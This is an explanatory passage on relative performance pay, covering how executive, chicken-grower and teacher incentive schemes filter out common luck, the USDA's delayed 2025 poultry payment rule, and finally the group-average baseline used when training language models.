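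The written terms still don't cover everything a board does. De Angelis and Grinstein checked a subsample of awards and found that companies paid what the relative terms required. But most oil companies leave room for discretion in annual bonuses, and boards can use it to make pay depend on luck again. After the oil price crash of late 2015, half of 32 large producers used subjective judgments to pay less than their bonus formulas implied, according to a pay consultant whom Davis and Hausman quote.

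### Where companies use relative pay

Checking whether companies use relative pay where it would help most may test the theory better than measuring how often they use it overall. In *The Role of Common Risk in the Effectiveness of Explicit Relative Performance Evaluation*, Tice (2023) models the noise that comparison with peers adds. In line with the variance formulas, the paper predicts a net benefit when the comparison removes a large amount of common risk.

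In Tice's data, companies with relative pay outperformed similar companies without it when they were highly exposed to common shocks and their chosen peers captured much of that exposure. These companies also took more risk and were less likely to underinvest, as one would expect if protection from market swings made executives less timid. This is only an association, because boards choose their contracts, and a board good enough to pick informative peers may run a better company for other reasons.

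Wu, Ieong and Thomas (2025), in *Exposures to Common Shocks Along Supply Chains and Relative Performance Evaluation in CEO Compensation Contracts*, find that companies in industries more exposed to supply-chain shocks use relative pay more often and base a larger fraction of pay on it. An industry is more exposed if it has links to many others or is far upstream from the final consumer. An industry's position in the supply network also helps explain which peers its companies choose. Since no single board has much control over that position, this seems stronger evidence for filtering than a simple count of contracts.

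### Why boards might leave luck in

One explanation is that removing luck from pay is expensive. Indexing an option to the market in effect raises its target, which can weaken the incentive, so the company has to grant more options. Edmans and colleagues describe a calibration in which indexing every option would raise the cost of pay by 50 percent on average. If each company instead indexed the proportion that was best for it, costs would fall by only 2.3 percent, and three quarters of companies would index nothing. Executives may also be able to offset market risk by trading an index themselves. These arguments partly explain why executives' wealth follows the market, but not why boards fire executives after a bad year for the industry.

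Product-market competition can give shareholders a reason to reward executives for their rivals' success. A chief executive who loses pay whenever competitors prosper has a reason to cut prices to hurt them, even when this also hurts the company. In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1996) argue that shareholders may want to soften this competition by linking pay positively to rivals' results. They found that this link was stronger in more competitive industries, where the problem should be worse. The explanation works less well for oil producers, because few of them can influence the world price at which they sell.

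Executive pay may also rise with the market because of competition for talent, without any failure of contracting. In *Incentive Pay and the Market for CEOs*, Himmelberg and Hubbard argue that few people can run a large, complex corporation. A boom that raises the value of companies also raises the value of having such a person in charge, so competition bids up their pay. An economist who sees this increase might wrongly conclude that boards failed to filter out market shocks.

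Companies may also use relative pay to retain talented executives. A chief executive who repeatedly beats similar companies looks skilled and may attract outside offers. De Angelis and Grinstein found that relative pay was more common where executives could more easily take their skills elsewhere, and that the awards usually required the executive to stay for several years. Companies trying to retain executives could therefore let pay rise with both the market and performance relative to peers.

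If boards raise pay in booms to keep executives from leaving, luck should affect pay most where companies often hire executives from outside. Davis and Hausman cite earlier research showing that oil and gas companies seldom do so, yet luck has a large effect on pay there. Retention probably doesn't fully explain that effect in the oil and gas industry.

One possible explanation is that executives have captured the boards that set their pay, which would let them benefit from good luck while resisting pay cuts for bad luck. Two of Davis and Hausman's findings fit this explanation. Pay rose more when oil prices rose than it fell when they fell, and oil prices affected pay more at companies with more insiders on the board. Pay could also follow the oil price because executives need to work harder during a boom, but the simplest version of that explanation doesn't account for either finding.

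Even so, the asymmetry does not prove managerial power. Davis and Hausman cite research in which it appeared at companies paying below the median of their peers, which suggests that those boards were raising pay to the market rate. The dismissals are also hard to reconcile with managerial power, because an executive who controlled the board would be unlikely to let it fire them for an industry downturn. Different boards may have different motives, and Davis and Hausman do not claim to be able to separate managerial power from shareholders' interests.

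### Who counts as a peer

All these explanations assume that filtering is weak. It may only look weak because economists have compared companies with the wrong peers.

An example with the earlier variances shows how large this error can be. Let the common shock to a company's return have variance 4 and the company's individual noise have variance 1. Suppose the board removes the common shock completely, so that pay rises by one unit for each point of the company's individual return. A researcher who measured the common shock exactly would find coefficients of 1 on the company's return and −1 on the peers' return. If the researcher instead uses a broad index that tracks the shock with an independent error of variance 4, the coefficients become 0.33 and −0.17. The board then seems to remove only half of the common shock and to offer a third of the incentive it actually offers.

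In *Peer firms in relative performance evaluation*, Albuquerque (2009) argues that errors of this kind explain the mixed results. Two companies in the same industry may react differently to the same shock if one is much larger, because size affects technology, organisational complexity and access to credit. Matching companies on each of these characteristics separately would make the groups too small and therefore noisy, so Albuquerque compared each company with others in the same industry and size quartile.

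With these peers, both the level and the growth of pay showed systematic evidence of filtering. Albuquerque reports no consistent evidence when the peers were the S&P 500 or the whole industry, in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2009). This makes it harder to interpret Gibbons and Murphy's stronger result for the market than for the industry, though their data came from an earlier period.

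The size-matched peer group has an economic rationale, which helps answer the concern that a researcher who tries enough groups will eventually find one that shows relative evaluation. Edmans and colleagues also describe a study by Lewellen that avoided the choice by using the main competitors that companies named in their annual reports, and it also found relative evaluation. Poorly chosen peers cannot explain the oil results in the same way, because the price of oil measures the shock directly.

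Boards face the same difficulty when they write contracts, and their choices are not always obvious. About a third of the performance peers in De Angelis and Grinstein's data came from outside the company's broad industry. Companies also seldom listed each other as peers, so a chief executive was often compared with companies whose own executives were compared with a different group. To judge such choices, Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Peer Group Opportunity Set*, built an algorithm that imitates the selection process to create a plausible peer group for any company, including those that don't use relative pay. Most companies' decisions were consistent with sharing risk efficiently, but some didn't use relative pay even though an effective peer group was available.

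The choice of reference can therefore decide what an economist concludes about a board, as well as what the board rewards.

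## Chicken farmers paid against the group average

Economists studying executives often had to guess which peers a board was using for comparison. American contracts for raising broilers, which are chickens grown for meat, specify both the comparison group and the pay formula. Contract farms raised almost 97 percent of US broilers in 2012, according to *The Broiler Industry Competition and Policy Challenges*, in the magazine Choices.

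Hegde and Vukina describe the arrangement in *Risk Sharing in Broiler Contracts* (2003). A processing company owns the birds, delivers them to the farm as day-old chicks, and supplies their feed and medication. The farmer, or grower, provides the chicken houses, equipment, utilities and labour. After seven or eight weeks, the company collects the birds and calculates what its chicks, feed and medication cost per pound of live chicken on that farm. It then compares this cost with the average for the settlement group, which consists of all growers whose birds it collected in the same week.

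### One settlement

The grower's rate per pound is

rate = B + β · (c̄ − c)

Here B is the base rate, c is the grower's own cost per pound and c̄ is the group's average cost. The piece rate β determines how much of the gap between these costs reaches the grower. It was 1 in the contracts that Hegde and Vukina studied and in the five that Wang and Vukina studied in *Sorting into Contests* (2017). The company calculates costs using fixed prices for chicks and feed, so a rise in the market price of feed doesn't affect the result.

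Suppose the base rate is 6 cents and four growers each deliver 200,000 pounds of chicken. Their average cost is 36 cents.

| Grower | Cost per pound | Average minus own cost | Rate per pound | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 cents | +2 | 8 cents | $16,000 |
| B | 35 cents | +1 | 7 cents | $14,000 |
| C | 36 cents | 0 | 6 cents | $12,000 |
| D | 39 cents | −3 | 3 cents | $6,000 |

The company pays $48,000 in total, the same as if everyone had received the base rate, because D's deduction covers the bonuses of A and B.

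Suppose a heatwave makes every flock eat more feed per pound gained, adding 2 cents to each grower's cost. The average rises to 38 cents and all four payments stay the same. If the company had used a fixed standard of 36 cents, each payment would have fallen by $4,000, leaving D with $2,000.

Most executive contracts with relative pay reward rank, but a chicken grower's pay depends on how far the grower's cost is from the group average. A can earn more by extending a lead, and D can earn more by catching up partway. Hegde and Vukina show that growers of every ability therefore have the same incentive to put in effort. This incentive is slightly weaker than under a fixed standard, because each grower's own cost is part of the average. If C saves 1 cent per pound, the average falls by a quarter of a cent, so C's rate rises by only three quarters of a cent. In a group of N growers, the rate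 rises by (N − 1)/N of the saving, or 0.95 of it with twenty growers. The same arithmetic applies when developers score a language model's attempts against their average.

Knoeber and Thurman (1994), in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, used broiler records to test three predictions of tournament theory. The first is that adding the same amount to every prize leaves performance unchanged. In the settlement above, a higher base would benefit A and D equally without changing what either gains from cutting costs. The second is that abler players in a mixed group will take fewer risks, and the third is that organisers will handicap unequal players or avoid mixing them. The evidence was consistent with all three.

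Avoiding mixed groups is less clearly a good idea. Vukina and Zheng (2011) used payroll data from one contract in *Homogenous and Heterogenous Contestants in Piece Rate Tournaments* and estimated that both the company and its growers could gain if groups were more mixed.

### What the group average removes

Weather, feed quality and chick quality are the main common shocks. Other problems, such as a broken automatic feeder or a collapsed roof, affect only one farm, and the grower still bears most of their cost under the comparison.

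Chick quality can fall into either category. If the company sends weak chicks to all four farms and every cost rises by 2 cents, the growers lose nothing. This seems fair, since the company chose the chicks. If only C receives weak chicks, C's cost rises to 38 cents and the average to 36.5. C then loses $3,000, and the other three gain $1,000 each. Wang and Vukina consider chick quality much more important than growers' effort in determining how many birds die, so good management may not be able to prevent C's loss.

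Growers have also suspected companies of manipulating these deliveries. *Tournaments, Risk Perceptions, and Fairness* (Wu and Roe, 2003) cites a study by Leegomonchai and Vukina that found no significant evidence that companies varied the quality of chicks and feed according to growers' ability. That makes this kind of favouritism less likely, but growers can still receive unequal chicks by chance.

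The average also hides errors that all the growers make. If all four growers keep their houses at the wrong temperature and waste 1 cent of feed per pound, the company bears the cost. A fixed standard would reveal the waste only if the company knew what a well-run house could achieve. A standard based on the same growers' past costs would already include the waste.

### Group composition risk

A grower's payment also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose C again has a cost of 36 cents, but the other three growers have costs of 32, 33 and 35. The average is now 34 cents, so C receives 4 cents per pound, or $8,000 in total, a third less for the same result. Economists call this group composition risk. Growers can do little about it, because group membership depends on when the company delivers and collects the birds. Wang and Vukina note that growers don't know the size or make-up of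 their group when they sign. *Regulating Broiler Contracts* (Tsoulouhas and Vukina, 2001) attributes much of growers' discontent to this risk.

The variance formulas for colleagues can include it. Let σₐ² be the variance of ability among growers, and compare one grower with the average of n others drawn at random. The variances of the grower's adjusted score are

fixed standard: σ꜀² + σᵤ²

comparison: σᵤ² + (σᵤ² + σₐ²)/n

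The comparison is less risky if the common variance σ꜀² exceeds (σᵤ² + σₐ²)/n. *The League Composition Effect in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Players* (Levy and Vukina, 2004) estimated the three variances from broiler production data. Abilities differed, but the common shock had a larger variance than all the other variances combined, as Wu and Roe report. With variances like these, even a comparison with a single other grower would reduce risk.

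This assumes the group keeps changing. Levy and Vukina show that if groups are fixed and the time horizon is long enough, growers and the company together do better under piece rates, which depend only on a grower's own result. Good and bad weather average out over many flocks, but a grower always compared with the same strong neighbours loses money every time.

The table illustrates this for a common variance of 4, individual and ability variances of 1 each, and ten other growers. It gives the variance of a grower's average adjusted score over several flocks, before the grower knows who the others will be.

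| Flocks | Fixed standard | Same group every time | New group every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 39 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With a permanent group, comparison with the group average is less risky than a fixed standard for the first 39 flocks, or nearly eight years at five flocks a year. After that, the fixed standard is less risky. In Levy and Vukina's data the groups broke up quickly, so they concluded that the comparison was probably better in practice.

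However, changing the group's members may not fully solve the problem. Wang and Vukina found that more skilled growers tended to choose contracts for larger chickens, so a grower with such a contract will keep facing strong competitors even if the members change. In return, these contracts have higher base rates.

### Replacing the average with a fixed standard

Growers' organisations have often asked for fixed standards instead. Tsoulouhas and Vukina's analysis suggests that if regulators impose a fixed standard but let the company set the piece rate, growers could have less protection against swings in income and be no better off overall. Both protection and welfare can improve if regulators also control the piece rate.

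Under a fixed standard of 36 cents, the heatwave's extra 2 cents of cost lowers a grower's rate by 2 cents if the piece rate β is 1, but by only 1 cent if β is 0.5. The lower piece rate protects the grower but also halves the reward for saving feed. Helal (2002) explains in *Protecting Contract Growers of Broiler Chicken Industry* that Tsoulouhas and Vukina found that a fixed standard alone reduces the combined gains of company and growers, while a fixed standard with a rule for the piece rate may or may not reduce them.

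Helal suggests keeping the comparison but making it more generous, for example by measuring each grower against 105 percent of the others' average cost. In the settlement above, this would add about 1.8 cents to everyone's rate. It would help growers much as a higher base rate would, at least until the company lowered the base in response. It would not reduce group composition risk.

*The Welfare Effects of Banning Tournaments When Commitment Is Impossible* considers a company that cannot promise to keep its terms unchanged. Growers may then hold back because they fear that good results will lead to tougher contracts, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. Banning comparisons between growers can reduce this problem, but in a model fitted to published broiler data, the ban seldom increased total gains.

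### Wu and Roe's experiment

Farm records can't easily show how the same people would behave under both systems, so Wu and Roe (2003) tested both in a laboratory in *Performance and Welfare Effects of Tournament Contracts*. They ran four experiments with twelve students each. In every round, each student chose an effort level from 0 to 100, and higher effort cost more. One student drew a number that was added to everyone's effort as the common shock, and each student then drew an individual number.

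In the comparison sessions, the student with the higher total in each pair won the larger of two payments. In the fixed-standard sessions, every student whose total exceeded 41 won the larger payment. Wu and Roe kept the overall variance at 500 but varied how much of it came from the common shock. They set the payments so that a student indifferent to risk should choose an effort of 37 and expect to earn about 47 cents per round under either system.

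After one session of each kind, the students bid for places in a second pair of sessions, which gave Wu and Roe data from more experienced and motivated players. The table shows the averages from those later sessions. Earnings are in cents per round, after subtracting the cost of effort.

| Common share of variance | Effort, comparison | Effort, fixed standard | Earnings, comparison | Earnings, fixed standard |
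|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7 | 36.4 | 41 | 49 |
| 10% | 40.1 | 43.3 | 41 | 50 |
| 50% | 36.6 | 40.6 | 46 | 47 |
| 70% | 32.1 | 39.9 | 49 | 45 |

Students earned more under the fixed standard unless the common shock was large. The published version, *Behavioral and Welfare Effects of Tournaments and Fixed Performance Contracts* (Wu and Roe, 2005), reports the same pattern.

Under the comparison, the students' earnings after effort costs rose from 41 cents with a 10 percent common share to 49 cents with a 70 percent share because they worked less. Their average payment before those costs was fixed at about 61 cents, since each pair always had one winner and one loser. Wu and Roe suggest that risk-averse students needed less effort to protect themselves once the comparison had removed more of the risk. An employer might not welcome the lower effort. When Wu and Roe assumed that revenue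 rose in proportion to output, the employer generally did better under the fixed standard, but when they assumed that output above a target was worth little, the comparison gave slightly higher profits in the later sessions with large common shocks.

Under the fixed standard, one number drawn each round affected everyone's earnings, so a few lucky or unlucky draws could also account for some of the difference. In the earlier sessions with a 70 percent common share, students earned 57 cents under the fixed standard and 48 under the comparison during the first five rounds, then equal amounts under both during the next five.

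Pairs are also a hard test of the comparison, because a single opponent adds far more individual noise than the average of a real settlement group does. The experiment is better evidence about how people react to competition than about where the break-even point lies on real farms.

The students' opinions may help explain why growers dislike comparisons that reduce their risk. Wu and Roe's study of fairness drew on seven such experiments, with 79 students. Sixty-six of them thought the comparison was riskier than the fixed standard, although in four of the seven experiments it wasn't. More than half felt strongly that the fixed standard was fairer. The experiments involved no company that could send anyone bad chicks, so distrust of companies can't be the whole explanation.

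### The dispute over regulation

The US Department of Agriculture has considered regulating these comparisons since at least 1997. In January 2025 its Agricultural Marketing Service published a rule that would keep them but limit their effect on pay. According to the agency's *FAQs for Poultry Grower Payments Systems and Capital Improvement Systems*, a company could no longer reduce a grower's rate because of a comparison with others. If comparison-based payments exceeded 25 percent of all payments to growers at one of the company's local operations in a calendar year, the agency would presume a violation, though the company could rebut this.

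In the worked settlement, D would receive at least the base rate of 6 cents, which would raise the company's total bill from $48,000 to $54,000. To keep the bill at $48,000, the company could try to lower the base to 5.25 cents. D's payment would then rise from $6,000 to $10,500, while C's would fall from $12,000 to $10,500. To catch such changes, the rule requires companies to submit their contracts for review if average payments fall during a three-year transition, but here the average would stay the same.

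Removing deductions would also take away D's incentive to cut costs from 39 to 37 cents, because D would still be worse than average and receive only the base rate. A floor on executive pay creates the same problem, since further information about performance has no effect once pay is at the floor. The 25 percent limit would probably have less effect, because the agency's review of a representative sample of companies suggests that performance payments in most local operations already make up no more than 26 percent of the total.

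The rule would also require companies to ensure that differences in the chicks and feed they supply don't meaningfully affect growers' relative pay, generally over a year or less. Random distribution would usually satisfy this requirement. If a fair comparison was impossible, for instance because one farm had received diseased chicks, the company would have to use another payment method, such as the grower's average rate over the last five flocks. This seems the best-targeted part of the rule because it deals with luck that the group average can't remove, while preserving the average's protection against shocks that affect all growers.

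None of this is in force yet. On 1 June 2026 the USDA published a rule in the Federal Register delaying the effective date from 1 July 2026 to 31 December 2027 while it considers what to do with the original rule. About 2,700 of the more than 2,800 comments opposed the delay, but about 2,600 of those were form letters. About a dozen supported it, including those from a large poultry company and two trade associations.

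Growers and their supporters argued that unpredictable or inadequate pay would drive more farmers out of business during the delay. They said the agency had counted the cost of compliance but not the value of a guaranteed minimum rate, which would help growers plan and manage their finances. They also considered the compliance costs insignificant for an industry with annual sales of more than $45 billion.

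Supporters of the delay argued that the rule could harm growers, processors and consumers, and questioned whether it was consistent with the law it is based on. Some also wanted more analysis of its effect on companies that don't control all the supplies their growers use. The agency agreed that it needed more time, citing a request from Congress for a delay and its own estimate that the rule would have significant costs and no quantifiable benefits. Opponents replied that the request from Congress appeared only in an explanatory statement and had no legal force.

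The industry also defends its contracts more generally as protection for farmers. The National Chicken Council's *Competition in Broiler Sector Benefits Chicken Farmers, Companies, and Consumers, Study Finds* reports on a study the council commissioned, which argues that fixed contract terms protect growers from swings in companies' profit margins. An independent study, Knoeber and Thurman's *Don't Count Your Chickens* (1995), supports this. It simulated the incomes of 75 growers over four years and found that contracts shifted most of the risk to the companies. But most of that risk came from prices, and a contract with a fixed cost standard could protect growers from prices equally well, so this protection is only a weak argument for comparing growers, though a good one for contracts.

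The agency says existing research doesn't show how growers would respond if deductions ended and performance pay varied less. The experiments and models described above don't settle this, because they compare full tournaments with fixed standards. Opponents of the delay doubted that waiting would help, since contracts vary by region and growers may fear retaliation for speaking to officials. They pointed instead to a court-approved settlement that already requires the poultry company Wayne-Sanderson Farms to limit performance pay and stop reducing growers' base pay. The agency replied that the settlement covers only one company and includes no equivalent of the fair-comparison duty. Still, Wayne-Sanderson's records could show whether below-average growers become less careful when they no longer face deductions.

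## Teachers paid by rank or by fixed proficiency levels

Schools have no unit for measuring learning the way a poultry company can measure a grower's result in cents per pound. Raising a test score from 40 to 50 may take more or less teaching than raising it from 80 to 90, depending on which questions the examiners chose. Scores also depend on what pupils knew at the start of the year, which differs from class to class. A school system that pays teachers for results therefore has to decide what to compare a score with, and whether the size of the difference means anything.

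### Whom a pass mark helps

The simplest fixed standard is a pass mark, with the teacher rewarded for each pupil who reaches it. The usual worry is that teachers will neglect pupils far from the mark, because helping them seldom changes whether they pass.

Suppose luck shifts each pupil's score with a standard deviation of 1, and extra teaching raises the expected score by 0.2. The table shows how the extra teaching changes the pupil's chance of passing and of outscoring a similar pupil who gets none.

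| Expected score before extra teaching | Chance of passing | Chance of outscoring a similar pupil |
|---|---|---|
| 2 below the pass mark | 2.3% to 3.6% | 50% to 55.6% |
| At the pass mark | 50% to 57.9% | 50% to 55.6% |
| 2 above the pass mark | 97.7% to 98.6% | 50% to 55.6% |

A teacher paid for each pass earns about six times as much from helping a pupil at the pass mark as from giving the same help to a pupil far below it. If the teacher is instead paid when pupils outscore similar pupils, that help earns the same amount whichever pupil receives it.

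Chicago's schools showed a similar pattern after the city began holding them accountable for test results in 1996, and again after the federal No Child Left Behind law took effect there in 2002. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found noteworthy gains in reading and maths among pupils in the middle of the achievement range but not among the weakest.

Officials can also change the pass mark. No Child Left Behind required every pupil to be proficient by 2014 but let each state define proficiency. In Illinois, the share of eighth graders who counted as proficient in maths jumped from 54.3 percent in 2005 to 78.2 percent in 2006, when the state introduced new tests. In *Aiming for Efficiency Rather than Proficiency*, Neal (2010) writes that he knows of no change in teaching that could explain the jump. The case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check that a new pass mark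 is as demanding as the old one, though it doesn't prove manipulation.

Neal would rather have schools compete with others that serve similar pupils. If 90 percent of pupils at a school in a poor neighbourhood are proficient, the school would fail a target of 100 percent, yet it might be doing better than almost every comparable school. Closing it would probably send its pupils to worse schools.

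### Pay for percentile

Barlevy and Neal (2009), in *Pay for Percentile*, turned this idea into a pay scheme. Pupils take a test at the start of the school year, and the education authority groups those with the same score. They take another test at the end of the year, and the authority ranks each pupil within the group. A teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of the class's percentile ranks. If a pupil outscores 70 percent of the group, the teacher in effect wins 70 percent of the contests with teachers of similar pupils.

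Barlevy and Neal show that this can induce efficient effort, meaning that teachers work up to the point where a little more teaching would cost them as much as it is worth to society. Let w be the value to society of one more point of learning, and let h be the increase in a pupil's chance of winning a contest when the pupil learns one more point. The authority sets

bonus for winning = w / h

One more point of learning then earns the teacher h × w/h = w on average, which is its full value to society. For example, if a point is worth $10 and raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the bonus should be $200, so that an extra point earns the teacher 0.05 × $200 = $10 on average. If there are many rivals, the authority divides the bonus among the contests. It can lower base salaries to offset the bonuses an average teacher will win. To estimate h, Barlevy and Neal suggest giving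 a few randomly chosen pupils extra classes and seeing how much more often they beat their peers.

The proof assumes that the teachers are equally able and that the pupils in each contest start from the same point. If classmates affect one another's learning, the pupils in each contest must also come from classes with a similar make-up. Chance must also have enough effect on the results. When it has little effect, a small amount of extra teaching nearly decides a contest, so h is large and the bonus is small. A teacher might then prefer to do less work and lose. Barlevy and Neal also advise against contests within a school, because these could discourage teachers from helping each other.

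Barlevy and Neal show that paying teachers for the gap between each pupil's achievement and the group's average, without using ranks, would also produce efficient effort if the authority knew how to convert test scores into skill. This is close to the chicken growers' formula, applied to each pupil. Ranks make the conversion unnecessary, so the authority can use completely new questions every year, and teachers gain little from coaching pupils on old ones. Total bonus pay is fixed, so teachers as a group cannot increase it by lobbying for an easier test.

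Ranks cannot show whether pupils as a whole are learning more. If every teacher skips fractions, total bonuses are the same as if every teacher had taught them well. Barlevy and Neal therefore recommend tracking absolute progress with a separate test that is given to a sample of schools and does not affect pay.

### The trial in Tanzania

In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (2023), Mbiti, Romero and Schipper compared percentile pay with pay for fixed proficiency levels in 180 Tanzanian primary schools. They randomly assigned 60 schools to percentile pay, 60 to the proficiency scheme, which they called Levels, and 60 to a control group without bonuses. Both schemes had the same bonus budget, about $3 per pupil, and covered the first three grades. The average bonus was roughly half a month's pay.

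Under Levels, teachers earned money for each pupil who showed a particular skill at the end of the year, such as counting in first grade or division in third grade. A single pass mark encourages teachers to neglect pupils who are unlikely to reach it. Using several thresholds was meant to counter this, since a pupil with no hope of passing in multiplication might be close to passing in addition.

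Mbiti and colleagues' model predicted that teachers would put in more effort under percentile pay than under pay for fixed proficiency levels. The table shows how far each group's pupils were ahead of the control group after two years, in standard deviations of test scores. One of the two tests determined the bonuses, and the other was used only for research.

| Test | Levels | Percentile pay | Difference |
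|---|---|---|---|
| Used for bonuses | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.096 (p = 0.097) |
| Research only | 0.095 | 0.041 | 0.053 (p = 0.27) |

If the two schemes were equally effective, chance would produce a gap as large as the one on the bonus test about one time in ten. On the research test, chance could easily explain both the gap between the schemes and percentile pay's lead over the control group. The two tests covered similar material, so the effects were probably larger on the bonus test because teachers got pupils to take it more seriously.

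On the research test, the two schemes had almost the same effect in maths (0.07 standard deviations), and Levels had a larger effect only in Kiswahili, the language of instruction. The trial is therefore good evidence that Levels did at least as well as percentile pay, but weaker evidence that it did better. In the second year, Levels also reduced the share of pupils repeating a grade by 3.3 percentage points, while percentile pay had no detectable effect.

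The feared neglect of some pupils did not occur. In the second year, pupils under Levels gained by similar amounts whatever their starting scores, and their results did not bunch around the pass marks. The pass marks seem to have been close enough together to give teachers a reason to help nearly everyone.

Levels may have done so well because its targets were clear. A teacher whose pupil must learn to subtract knows what to teach next, but a teacher whose pupil must outscore unknown pupils across the country does not. Confusion about the rules seems a less likely explanation, because Mbiti and colleagues explained both schemes carefully and most teachers in each group answered questions about them correctly. But teachers under percentile pay expected bonuses 18 percent lower than teachers under Levels did, perhaps because contest results are harder to predict.

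Percentile pay had larger estimated effects in schools where at least half of the teachers had taken part in an earlier bonus trial with a single threshold. Its effect on the bonus test in those schools was 0.17 in both years. In the other schools, it had no positive effect in the first year and a statistically uncertain effect of 0.08 in the second. Levels had larger estimated effects than percentile pay in both groups of schools, so inexperience can explain only part of its advantage.

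Levels was also cheaper, at $7.23 per pupil against $8.73, because it didn't need a test at the start of the year. Mbiti and colleagues calculate that it produced 3.04 standard deviations of learning per $100, compared with 1.48 for percentile pay. Most of this difference comes from the test results, since percentile pay would still have produced only 1.80 if it had cost as little as Levels. The calculation uses the bonus test, on which both schemes look better.

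### A fixed standard with a shared budget

Levels was not a purely fixed standard. Each skill had a set budget, which the organisers divided by the number of pupils who passed:

teacher's payment = budget × own pupils' passes / all passes

Suppose the budget for addition is $1,000 and 250 pupils pass, so each pass is worth $4. A teacher with 20 passes earns $80. If an easier test doubles the passes in every class, each pass is worth $2, and the teacher's 40 passes still earn $80. Dividing a fixed budget by the number of passes removes the effect of an easy or hard test, much as subtracting the group average does for chicken growers. Teachers as a group also gain nothing from a lower pass mark, because the total they receive stays the same.

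The average school had only 1.6 percent of the pupils, so one more pass hardly changed the rate, and the teacher kept nearly all of that pass's value. Paying by levels still left some of a teacher's pay to luck, because a teacher whose pupils already knew a lot at the start of the year could expect more passes. Percentile pay corrected for this.

Dividing a budget among passes handles shared errors differently from subtracting a baseline. If most teachers neglect a skill, few pupils pass and each pass pays more. In third grade, a pass in multiplication paid $1.74 and a pass in addition 33 cents. A high rate could mean either that teachers had neglected a skill or that it was hard to learn, and teachers learned the exact rates only after the tests. But they knew from the published list that multiplication counted, even if none of their colleagues was teaching it well.

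In both groups, a teacher's pay depended on how other teachers' pupils did. Levels added a fixed description of what pupils had to learn. The trial therefore does not show that absolute standards work better than comparisons.

### The trial in China

A Chinese trial seems to point the other way. Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016), in *Pay by Design*, randomly assigned 216 rural primary schools to a control group or to one of three bonus schemes for sixth-grade maths teachers. All three schemes ranked teachers against others in their prefecture and paid more for each step up the ranking. They differed in what determined the rank:

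- the class's average score at the end of the year
- its average gain since the previous year
- its average percentile among pupils with the same starting score

After one year, percentile pay raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group. The other two schemes had no significant effect on average scores. Percentile pay beat the gains scheme by 0.147 standard deviations. It beat the average-score scheme by only 0.064, a difference that could have been due to chance. A comparison of the full range of scores gave somewhat stronger evidence of a difference between those two schemes (p = 0.068), but Loyalka and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the evidence that percentile pay beats the average-score scheme is weaker than the evidence that it beats the gains scheme.

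Doubling the bonuses made no significant difference, which suggests that how performance was measured mattered more than the size of the bonus. Teachers paid by percentile covered more advanced material, and their pupils did better on both easy and hard questions.

The likely reason is that percentile pay made the contests more equal. When teachers are ranked by average score, one with weak pupils has little chance of winning, however hard they work, and one with strong pupils may not need to try. Ranking by gains corrects for the starting level, but it is still unfair if some pupils improve more easily than others. Luck on either the first or the second test also affects the gain. Percentile pay compares pupils only with others who started at the same level, so effort has more influence on who wins.

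The choice of measure may also have affected which pupils teachers helped. Before the trial, teachers estimated how much each pupil would improve with an extra hour of tuition a week. Under the average-score and gains schemes, the effect was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher for the pupils teachers thought they could help most than for those they thought they could help least. There was no significant pattern of this kind under percentile pay. However, the difference between the schemes was uncertain because the teachers' estimates covered only some pupils.

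The two trials do not contradict each other, because "levels" meant different things in each. China's levels scheme ranked teachers by their classes' average scores, with no pass marks or list of skills, while Tanzania's paid them for each skill a pupil mastered. Percentile pay had a similar effect in both countries, 0.13 standard deviations on Tanzania's bonus test after two years and 0.13 to 0.15 in China after one, but it was compared with a different scheme in each. The results suggest that a contest between teachers should compare pupils who start at the same level, and that a good set of skill targets can work at least as well as such a contest.

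Skill targets may suit some subjects and ages better than others. Children in the first three grades have a short list of basic skills to learn, such as recognising numbers and reading words. Sixth-grade maths would probably be harder to divide into a few thresholds close enough together for every pupil.

Percentile pay has also worked in Rwanda, where Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) compared it with a fixed wage. They advertised jobs under one contract or the other, then unexpectedly reassigned some recruits, which let them separate the effect on effort from the effect on who applied. By the second year, greater effort had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations, and the total effect including recruitment was 0.20. But in a Ugandan trial that Mbiti and colleagues cite, percentile pay had almost no effect overall and helped only in schools with textbooks, which suggests that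 it does little when teachers lack the means to respond.

An authority that uses percentile pay can reward some contests more than others. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China*, by Chang, Wang and colleagues, reports a follow-up trial in 103 of the same Chinese schools, where teachers earned 60 percent more for improvement among the weakest third of pupils. Average scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations, and those of low achievers by 0.15. The gains for other pupils were small and insignificant. This suggests that the extra money directed teachers' attention, but the trial could not confirm it because no group of teachers was paid at the same rate for all pupils' improvement.

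None of these trials lasted long enough to show how teachers would behave under a permanent scheme. In Tanzania, teachers usually got a new class each year, so they had no reason to hold back to keep later targets low. Mbiti and colleagues expect cheating and teaching to the test to increase over time. Percentile pay may then work better, because the authority can change the test completely, whereas teachers can see from a published list of skills what they can leave out. Over the two years of the trial, though, they found no sign that either scheme had harmed learning in science, for which teachers earned no bonus.

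## Language models scored against the average of their own attempts

Comparing teachers is fairest when all their pupils start from the same point, which schools can only approximate. A developer can meet that condition exactly with a language model by having it answer one prompt eight times and scoring each answer against the average of the eight. This is now a standard way to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. Those marks already give the developer a fixed standard, but the method then subtracts the average from each one. This usually does little harm, but it matters a great deal when all eight answers are wrong.

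### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

The basic update is again

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The baseline b adds a term to every update. If b depends only on the prompt, that term averages to zero over the answers the policy might draw:

Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇ log π(y | x)

= b · Σ ∇π(y | x)

= b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers. The second line holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The third holds because probabilities add up to 1, so changing the parameters doesn't change their sum.

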